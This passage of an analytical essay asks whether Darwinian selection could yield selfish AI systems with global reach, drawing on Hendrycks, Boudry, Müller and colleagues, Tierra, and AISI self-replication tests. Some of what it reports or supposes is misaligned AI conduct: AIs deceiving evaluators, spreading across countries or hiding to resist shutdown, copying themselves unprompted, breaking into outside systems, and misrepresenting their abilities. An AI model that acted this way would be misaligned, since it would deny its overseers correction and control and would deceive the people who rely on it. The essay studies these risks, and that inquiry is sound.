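Competition then speeds this up. A company checks its AI's work carefully at first, but after a year without mistakes it stops checking and gives the AI broader goals, a bank account and control over other AIs. Companies that refuse to do this fall behind. Since a generation of AIs might last minutes, selection could do in a few years what takes many thousands of years among animals. Kin selection and repeated exchanges of favours lead animals to help one another, but Hendrycks argues that such mechanisms would not protect people and might make things worse, since AIs could gain more by cooperating with each other than with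 people.

His first premise is fairly secure, at least in the weak sense in which browsers undergo selection. The second depends heavily on how often people detect selfish behaviour. Suppose an agent that cuts corners earns its owner an extra £5,000 a month, but costs the owner £100,000 in future business if a customer finds out. Cutting corners pays only if the monthly chance of discovery is below 5 per cent, so selection would favour the dishonest agent only where customers rarely check.

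*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, treats the long trend towards automation as a sign that AIs are fitter than humans. This measures fitness by success at getting work. A cashier who loses her job to a machine doesn't have fewer children as a result, and the number of people has grown enormously since the first steam engines. Machines could take over every job without reducing the human population, as long as people could survive without those jobs.

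### What would connect selfish traits to global reach

An AI that deceived the manager of a single factory would be selfish in Hendrycks's sense but entirely local. His argument covers the traits of AI systems but not how far those systems will extend. To get from his conclusion to Proposition 6, one would have to show that selfish systems gain by operating in more places, and that their parts in different places act together.

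Self-preservation could provide the first step in the argument, because an AI is harder to shut down if it runs in several countries. If it runs in one country, and the authorities there have a 20 per cent chance of shutting it down each year, it will probably last no more than a few years. If it runs in five such countries, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five shut it down in the same year is about one in 3,000. Spreading out helps much less when the risks are connected. A developer that withdraws a model can usually stop every authorised copy on the same day, wherever it is, and identical copies share the same security flaws.

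The second link is harder to establish. In May 2017, WannaCry, a malicious program that locked people's files and demanded payment, spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. Its copies did very little together, so it was spread across the world the way dandelions are. Software can easily reach other continents, but Kaczynski's predictions about power and catastrophe require something more like an empire, with parts that share information and resources.

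### Domestication and escape

Breeders also practise selection, and the animals they produce are often gentler than their wild ancestors. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich use this comparison to answer Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection. But they argue that people with foresight decide which systems to keep, and mostly want obedient and helpful ones. Following Godfrey-Smith, they add that such direction makes the process less Darwinian. Even ruthless competition between companies need not favour selfish AIs, because the companies are competing to please their customers.

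In an essay on the website Human Progress, Boudry explains domestication as control over reproduction. Owners put down dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed them. Some breeds are aggressive towards other animals, but only because breeders wanted them to be. Animals that escape and breed without human control are feral, and by this standard even house cats are only partly domesticated.

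Even people who control reproduction can get results they did not want. Breeders chose pugs for their flat faces, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. A company that breeds AIs for friendliness could likewise produce AIs that also flatter people. Boudry and Friederich also accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's warning, that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision. They and Hendrycks therefore disagree mainly about whether people will keep control of copying.

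Kaczynski's claim about machines concerns a world with no people left to breed them, so an argument from domestication cannot refute it. Boudry and Friederich do show, however, that present AI companies are poor evidence for it. If an AI service spreads across the world because its owners chose to sell it there, that is deliberate expansion by a human group.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed the dispute in 2026 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the standards of fitness and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which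 selection arises in open environments without that control. Müller warned in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that evolving AI systems "will be particularly hard to control".

Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990. Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself, and its descendants competed for memory and processing time inside a computer. Parasites soon appeared that were about half as long, because they used their neighbours' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. Other programs then evolved ways to exploit the parasites. Nobody had planned these developments. However, Tierra ran in a closed environment, and its programs could not have survived outside it.

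Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that the ability to evolve may be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. A virus has no intelligence, yet it can be very dangerous. They also think the comparison with domestic animals is too comforting. Farmers selected cattle for milk and sheep for wool, which made little difference to how easily people could control them. But developers select AIs for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals. The NESS (2026), a science blog, adds that nobody has yet bred an animal more intelligent than humans.

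Boudry answered in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in Quillette. In the version on his own site, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he pointed out that chess programs have been far stronger than any human player for years without becoming harder to control. In his view, a drive for dominance comes from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess is a narrow example, however, because a program that can only choose moves has no means of resisting its owner. An agent with access to email, money and other computers has more ways to resist.

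They also disagree about what happens when control is divided. Müller and his co-authors observe that anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published it openly. The developer may select for docility, but a social network may favour versions that keep people scrolling, and criminals may favour those that evade security software. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, with many breeders. Thousands of farmers developed medieval crops without a central plan, and dog owners bred dogs in many different directions. He thinks varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs will converge on selfishness. This is a good answer to the claim that open copying is the same as blind evolution, but it is less reassuring about the criminals, since they would be selecting for exactly the abilities an AI needs to escape.

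Müller and his co-authors point out that any attempt at eradication that falls short of complete success selects for resistance. Suppose there are 100,000 unauthorised copies of an AI, of which 100 are good at hiding, and each security sweep removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. The share that are good at hiding rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent after one sweep and about 71 per cent after two. But only about 35 copies are then left, so a quick third effort might eliminate them. The outcome depends on whether the survivors can multiply faster than people can find them.

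Boudry agrees that eradicating feral AIs completely would be very difficult, but he expects a long arms race instead of a catastrophe. Computer viruses have spread since the 1980s, some of them altering their own code to avoid detection, and security companies have kept up well enough to keep the internet usable. Parasites also rarely exterminate their hosts, and feral AIs would face competition from domesticated ones that people had put to work hunting them. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors, so escaped AIs might also stay fairly docile. If AI generations are very short, though, those traits may not last long.

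Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry*, which responds to a shorter version of Boudry's argument, that breeding itself can go wrong. As systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by how they behave in tests, which may miss rare but disastrous failures. They also cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but think it could allow a transition to an ecosystem. Because society could collapse, they say, regulators should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

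Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that the same kind of precaution had delayed nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that many people had died as a result. He added that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Yet he and his opponents both support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They still disagree about how close the danger is, and neither side has offered a way to measure it.

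In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but argue that regulators cannot apply it without measurable limits. One possible measure, borrowed from epidemiology, is the average number of further copies that each unauthorised copy makes before someone removes it. If that number is 0.9, then 1,000 copies shrink to about 350 after ten generations. If it is 1.1, they grow to about 2,600. A small improvement in the copies' ability to hide or spread could therefore allow a population that would have died out to keep evolving.

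### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen made a more general complaint about predictions of AI catastrophe in a 2023 interview on the podcast EconTalk. He said that climate change and Covid had models that anyone could examine and test against data, whereas nobody seemed to have produced one for AI in twenty years of discussion. A verbal argument can be correct without a model. But anyone building a model has to specify how large an advantage selfish systems have, who controls copying, and what would happen if either assumption were wrong. Hendrycks says that the Price equation formally justifies his three conditions, but the equation is true by definition and cannot show that AIs will become selfish.

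Two papers from 2026 model part of the process. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models AIs that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each AI receives. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, so a population can return to where it started. By contrast, designs in this model form a tree that only grows outwards. The number of programs that would fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so the same program is unlikely to appear twice.

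In the long run, a program's success depends mostly on its "lineage exponent", roughly the average growth rate of its line of descendants. Suppose program A has a fitness of 10 and its descendants each have a fitness of 2, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants each have a fitness of 3. After one generation, A's line is ten times larger. After seven, B's line has 729 members and A's has 640, and B's lead keeps growing. An AI that is good at designing successors can therefore outcompete one that is better at its job.

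Harris found that, without further assumptions, fitness need not rise and could even fall towards zero. It rises to the highest level the lineage can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" line of copies like itself. Even then, people may not get what they want. If the evaluators' scores add deception to real ability, an AI with 7 points of ability and 3 of deception beats an honest one with 9 of ability, so selection favours both qualities. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks, where a system cannot gain by deceiving its evaluators.

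This comes close to what Cowen asked for, but it models breeding, because people control fitness throughout. The programs have no location and cannot communicate with one another. The model could bear on Proposition 6 only if someone added geography and made fitness depend on how widely a program operates.

The second model compares three ways of adapting to a changed environment. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, assume that each individual chooses one of two actions, *a* or *b*. Action *a* succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise *b* does. Those who choose wrongly leave no offspring, and the conditions are the same for everyone in a generation. If a fraction *f* of a lineage chooses *a*, the lineage grows fastest when *f* equals *p*. For any other value, it loses growth each generation equal to

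R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If *a* succeeds 70 per cent of the time but only half of the lineage chooses it, R is about 0.08, so the lineage grows about 8 per cent less per generation than it could.

Under Darwinian evolution, individuals cannot change their behaviour, so the population adapts only as those with the right behaviour spread, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at first. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. Under agent-directed evolution, they also create several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. Lo and Zhao show that when learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest. But if the test measures the wrong thing, trying more variants only makes the system reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

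Faster adaptation would reduce the role of natural selection. If machines can redesign themselves, those that would benefit from operating worldwide could acquire the necessary abilities before their local rivals had failed. Global systems would still emerge, as Kaczynski predicted, but mostly through design.

### Perfect copies

Living things copy their genes with errors, and organisations train their new staff imperfectly. Computers can copy a program exactly. Harris gives a formula for biological evolution that shows why this matters. Suppose that fitness falls away from the best design in a bell curve, and that offspring vary randomly around their parents in *d* characteristics. The long-run growth rate of a type is then

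λ = f_max × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

Here f_max is the fitness of the best design, and ν measures how large the copying errors are compared with the width of the curve. Suppose a delicate design has a fitness of 2 and a ν of 1, a sturdy one has a fitness of 1 and a ν of 0.01, and each has two characteristics. The delicate design's population is multiplied by only 0.76 each generation, because most of its offspring are defective. The sturdy design's is multiplied by 0.90, so it wins, although its best members are only half as fit. With exact copying, ν is zero for both, and the delicate design wins because its population doubles each generation while the sturdy one's stays the same.

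Machines can be copied exactly, so they could preserve complicated arrangements that would quickly deteriorate in a species or an empire, such as a set of procedures for coordinating thousands of sites. This favours global systems. But exact copying also gives selection no variation to act on, as in the self-correcting institution that *AGI and Lock-In* describes. Companies limit variation further by giving most of their customers the same few models and retiring old versions. With only a handful of leading models at any time, luck would matter a lot, as it does among a few giants in Moran's model.

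Uniformity is also risky. In Lo and Zhao's model, if every member of a lineage chooses *a*, and *a* succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the lineage has only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten generations. A lineage in which one member in ten chooses *b* grows more slowly while *a* succeeds but survives when *a* fails. Identical copies spread across every continent could all fail on the same day, so wide reach would protect them less than it protects a varied population.

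### Distance at machine speed

Moving to another continent is much easier for a program than for a government or a company with factories. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can transfer a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, although the copy is useless until someone provides suitable computers to run it. A program may not even need to move, because an AI service in one building can receive requests from every continent and answer them almost at once. That meets Kaczynski's test of getting information promptly and acting promptly. But because the service runs in one building, a single government could turn it off despite its global reach.

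Speed works in the opposite direction. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes about 100 milliseconds to cross 20,000 kilometres, half the Earth's circumference. This delay adds about a millionth to the time taken by a ministry that needs a day to reach a decision. A system that makes a decision every millisecond makes 100 before the signal arrives and another 100 before a reply comes back. If it can wait no more than ten decisions for a reply, its parts must be within 1,000 kilometres of one another. Proposition 4 still applies, but what counts as rapid communication depends on how fast the system acts, so a cable that is fast enough for a global human organisation may be fast enough only for a regional machine system.

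Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of human brains. Hanson expected a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a person. To such an em, the 200 milliseconds needed to send a question across the world and get an answer would feel like more than three minutes. He therefore expected most ems to crowd into a few very dense cities, where they could talk without noticeable delays. Faster minds would make distance matter more, the reverse of what Kaczynski saw in the history of transport.

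But a global organisation can work even when communication is slow. The Dutch East India Company lasted nearly two centuries with delays of eight months, and trading firms now do something similar on a much shorter timescale. They put computers beside each stock exchange to make the fastest decisions, while head office sets risk limits for the whole world. Even a mind that ran a million times faster than ours, a speed Hendrycks considers conservative for future AIs, would experience the 100-millisecond delay as about 28 hours, which is less time than a message took to travel between a Persian king and his frontier.

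Transport would be the greater difficulty. A cargo ship's month-long ocean crossing would seem to the same mind to take about 82,000 years. Kaczynski treated transport and communication as one limit, but for fast machines they would be very different. Messages could hold a worldwide system together, but building new factories and power stations would still take as long as ships need to arrive and concrete needs to set.

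### Models, agents and companies

For animals, it is usually clear what lives, dies and reproduces. For AI, it could be any of several things, and which one it is affects both what selection would favour and what a global system would be.

| Possible unit | How it spreads | What ends it | What global reach would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Its owner runs more copies | Its owner retires that version | Copies serve people worldwide, usually without acting together |
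| Agent (a model with instructions, tools and memory) | Users copy and adapt it | Users stop running it or lose access to the model | Copies in many countries share information and act together |
| Company | It gains customers, money and computers | It goes bankrupt, merges or loses its right to operate | Its services or offices operate worldwide |

Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", and that whole systems do not face pressure to survive. Drexler also points out that a single AI product may use dozens of models, each for a brief task, with no lasting entity behind them. If he is right, there is no obvious reason to expect selection under present methods to produce an AI that protects itself. A copy that deceives one customer does not leave more copies than an honest one, since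 both stop running when the task ends.

The argument is less convincing for agents that keep a memory, run for long periods and serve as templates for others. A developer may copy the agent that earned the most money, along with any dishonest habits that helped it do so. Selection can also favour different traits at different levels. A company does better if its agents finish their work cheaply and stop, but an agent that made itself hard to remove would stay in use longer, at the company's expense. Whether selfish agents spread would then depend on how well the company polices them and whether it loses customers to rivals that police theirs better.

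Companies fit Kaczynski's definition best, because they own property, act as a unit and can persist while replacing everything inside them. They are still human groups, so a worldwide AI company is an example of the first half of Proposition 6. If machines ran such a company without any people, it could keep its offices, contracts and customers on every continent. It would then be a global system of machines, but people would have made it global, and selection among machines would have played no part.

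## Do today's AI systems propagate and compete in this way?

Researchers have seen self-copying programs arise from random code, tested how well AI models could copy themselves, and bred AI agents in simulated markets. These experiments test different parts of the claim, and success in one is weak evidence for the others. A program can copy itself perfectly without any selection, and selection can act on things that cannot spread without help, such as maize, which no longer scatters its own seeds. There is much less evidence that selection shapes AI systems in ordinary use. That evidence would have to come from how people and companies adopt and abandon these systems.

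### Evolution in a block of memory

In Tierra, the digital world that Müller and his co-authors cite, programs occupied a block of memory that held 60,000 instructions. Each program could write only in its own part of the memory. Occasional errors made the programs vary. Ray (1991) explained in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that he set no standard of success because artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection".

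The smallest descendant of Ray's 80-instruction program had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times faster, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Larger programs also appeared, including one with more than 23,000 instructions, but some soon died out.

Tierra gives mixed support to Proposition 1, which predicts increasingly complex and subtle means of survival. Parasitism and immunity to parasites are subtle, but the fastest programs succeeded by becoming simpler. Russell Standish later measured the information in Tierra's programs and found no growth in complexity. Tierra also can't show that self-propagating systems arise on their own, because Ray wrote the first one by hand.

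Ray ran Tierra on a virtual computer, a program that imitates a machine, partly so that evolving code could not escape as a virus. He also doubted that the code of real machines could evolve much, because it is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change stops a program from working. He therefore gave Tierra a language of only 32 instructions. By his count, the language of Core Wars, a game in which programs compete for memory, effectively had about 100 billion, because each instruction could be combined with many different numbers.

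### Replicators from random code

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues began without a replicator. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random characters in a very simple programming language. In every round, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and separated the two halves. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner, but the researchers did not reward any particular behaviour.

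In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs, or replicators, took over within 16,000 rounds. Few of them can have been there from the start, because replicators had taken over in only three of another 1,000 runs that the researchers stopped after 128 rounds. A new replicator is easy to destroy while only one copy exists, and even one that the researchers wrote and added themselves took over within 128 rounds only 22 per cent of the time.

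Replicators also arose in the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor from the 1970s. The early ones copied themselves a few characters at a time. They were replaced by later ones that used the chip's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory. This is better evidence for Proposition 1 than Tierra's shrinking programs, because the replicators arose without a designer and then evolved a more effective way to spread.

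In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, by contrast, no replicators arose spontaneously in billions of executions, although ones the researchers wrote by hand did spread. The shortest they could write was 60 characters long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. A random string of 25 characters matches a particular one about once in 10⁶⁰ tries, so a replicator is unlikely to arise by chance even if many different strings would work. In these experiments, whether replicators arise seems to depend largely on the length of the shortest possible one.

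Members of the same Google team have since revised part of this account. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that can detect a replicator before it spreads. The original process took about 5 million programs, on average, to produce a replicator. Random strings took about 29 million, but only 450,000 when about half their characters were working instructions. Random generation can therefore produce replicators at least as easily as interaction can, although a replicator can't take over unless programs interact.

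*Computational Life* also describes an experiment in which 32,400 programs were placed on a 240-by-135 grid, and each could interact only with programs at most two places away. If any program could meet any other, and the number of copies doubled every round, a replicator would need about 15 rounds to fill the population. On the grid, a replicator that starts in the middle needs at least 60 rounds to reach the left and right edges, which gives different replicators time to establish themselves in different areas. Wider contact lets a single type take over sooner, as Kaczynski would have expected, but its copies, like WannaCry's, do not act together.

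A one-terabyte commercial AI model is more than 15 billion times as long as one of these 64-character programs, and no one expects such a model to assemble itself from random code. The experiments show that replication and selection can begin without a designer in some environments, but they don't show that this can happen on the internet.

### Can AI models copy themselves?

Companies have already built AI models, so the models do not have to arise by chance. But a model would have to spread without its owner's help to escape human control of copying. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simplified versions of the tasks this would require, such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing power.

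According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The leading models were best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI judged these models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

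A real attempt at self-replication would have to get through every stage without anyone stopping it. A model with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time. If its chance at each stage rose to 90 per cent, it would succeed about 66 per cent of the time. Steady progress on separate tasks could therefore sharply improve a model's ability to carry out the whole process. AISI claims that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but does not claim that a model that can do them all would succeed.

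These results describe models that are now more than a year old. In its 2025 report, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete on their own was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, AISI reported that this length was doubling "every few months" and that growth had sped up. AISI's earlier judgement about real-world replication may therefore be out of date.

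AISI also found no evidence that models were spontaneously trying to copy themselves. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as spontaneous, since a system might copy itself as a step towards some other goal.

Even a model that copied itself successfully would not be evolving if all its copies were identical. Unauthorised action is not in itself evidence of heritable variation or selection either. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. The break-ins would be such evidence only if the agents responsible left more copies than other agents did, and those copies inherited the tendency to break in.

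### Breeding agents in a simulated market

An AI agent's written instructions, or prompt, are much easier to vary than the model behind it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used prompts to create the conditions for natural selection. Each run had 20 agents, all based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. They answered an arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. When an agent ran out of money, the researchers' program replaced it with one that used a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

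Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) it wrote. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version without money, in which the program removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. They ran each version ten times.

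| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Writing costs money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal and copying | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

When writing cost money, the prompts that spread included "You are a silent calculator", and the agents largely stopped working through the sums. Selection for brevity made accuracy collapse, even though no one had rewarded wrong answers, because the model makes more mistakes when it writes out less of its working. The agents had no memory and never learned the market's rules, so they could not have been trying to win. This fits Kaczynski's view that competition doesn't require intent.

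Accuracy also rose in the version without money, perhaps because rewording tends to make prompts more careful, though ten runs are too few to rule out chance. In Price's equation, that effect would belong to the transmission term rather than to selection, and it could explain about half of the improvement in the market that punished mistakes. The fall in accuracy is clearer evidence of selection because it went against this tendency. In eight of the ten runs where writing cost money, every agent in the final round was descended from the same founder, which never happened when removal and copying were random.

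Ray's worry that code is brittle hardly applies to prompts. The experiment produced 1,751 prompts, and every agent submitted an answer in every round, even if many of the answers were wrong. Instructions in English can still work after changes that would break machine code, so AI agents may evolve more easily than ordinary software.

The researchers still controlled the copying and set the rules of success, so the experiment resembles breeding more than evolution in the wild. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where people check their work, but point out that people often can't or don't check it. The experiment used only one model, and because no agent could operate in more places than another, it did not test whether selection favours wider reach.

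### Selection, learning and training

In another experiment, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game in which each could give up resources to help another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and gave advice to the agents that replaced the rest. As Pilgrim and colleagues recount, cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those based on GPT-4o, and showed no reliable increase among those based on Gemini 1.5. The selection rule was the same for all three, so the models' existing tendencies must have mattered a great deal. Vallinder and Hughes had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much of the change came from selection and how much from the way agents altered the advice they received.

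*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares two ways for a group to adapt. Simple programmed agents copied strategies that earned more, with small random changes. Agents based on language models learned from results, proposed rules in words and voted on which to adopt. The models' built-in biases and the wording of their prompts partly determined whether useful rules emerged. Voting on a proposed rule is closer to planning than to natural selection, even if the rule then spreads because it works.

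In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents could reproduce, but evolution seems to have had little effect on their behaviour. Attacks stopped when all the agents survived and competed for mates instead. The paper attributes the agents' behaviour to what the model had already learned from human writing, and compares this learning to genetic memory. A population of agents can therefore appear to have evolved a strategy that its model had from the beginning.

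Imitation can also change a population quickly. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents copied one another's strategies over ten rounds of the Diner's Dilemma, a game in which people split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order something expensive. Higher punishment costs led all the agents to adopt cooperative strategies, though these results are preliminary and need more systematic testing.

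*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to how AI spreads in practice. Its simulated users choose a model and an attitude for their assistant, and tend to imitate users who do well. Each choice has a 0.25 per cent chance of changing at random. When given a "collective" attitude, assistants based on Gemini cooperated less than those based on Claude or GPT in all three games. If uncooperative assistants earned more for their users, imitation could make them more common, even though no assistant copies itself.

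Agents can also become deceptive without any selection among them. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and others in which agents bid for contracts, reflected on their performance and rewrote their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. Hendrycks expected selection to produce this kind of behaviour, but here each agent learned it for itself.

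### Who decides which models spread

In the market, companies decide which models to train, release and retire. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.4 the following March. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These generations are short, but a model does not necessarily change between releases. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 4.6 will keep the same underlying model for its lifetime, so all its customers use the same design, even if they give it different instructions. New variation in the model itself arises only when Anthropic builds another one.

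Users can sometimes keep a model in use after its developer tries to retire it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users liked GPT-4o's warm manner and protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, then removed it again in February 2026. This case nearly fits Hendrycks's argument that selection favours AIs that people find hard to give up, since users' attachment to GPT-4o kept it available for another six months. But its popularity gave it no control over its own copying, and OpenAI still decided whether to keep offering it.

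Retiring a model does not necessarily destroy it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the models it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. A retired model may be more like a stored seed than an extinct species, because its owner could start running copies again.

Market shares are limited evidence of selection between AI models. Suppose one company serves 60 per cent of customers with a model that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, and its only rival's model answers 70 per cent correctly. The larger company then replaces its model with one that answers 90 per cent correctly, and its market share rises to 65 per cent. Average accuracy across customers rises from 76 to 83 per cent. By the method that Dosi and colleagues used for productivity, the improved model accounts for 6.25 points of the gain and the movement of customers for only 0.75.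 The new model also reaches most of the market at once because the company switches its existing customers to it, so its success owes more to the company's earlier growth than to competition between models.

Openly published models are closer to a Darwinian population, since many people modify them and the developer cannot recall the copies. People can also remove the safeguards quickly and cheaply, according to AISI, so traits the original developer selected may soon disappear. AISI estimated in 2025 that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. However, people still choose which versions to download and provide the computers that run them, so this is still breeding in Boudry's sense.

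Agents with their own money might eventually need less help. AISI studied more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let AI systems carry out transactions rather than only read and analyse data. This is consistent with Hendrycks's prediction that people will give AIs more and more control. But AISI counted the tools on offer without measuring how often they were used or checking whether they worked as their publishers claimed.

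For now, the global systems in AI are companies rather than models. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and the service has kept growing as OpenAI has replaced the models behind it. Copies of a model that serve Kenya and Peru do not normally act together. But OpenAI can collect information from users in both countries and change the service for all of them on the same day, so it meets Kaczynski's test for operating across a region. It does not, however, offer ChatGPT in mainland China, where hundreds of millions of people use Chinese AI services instead.
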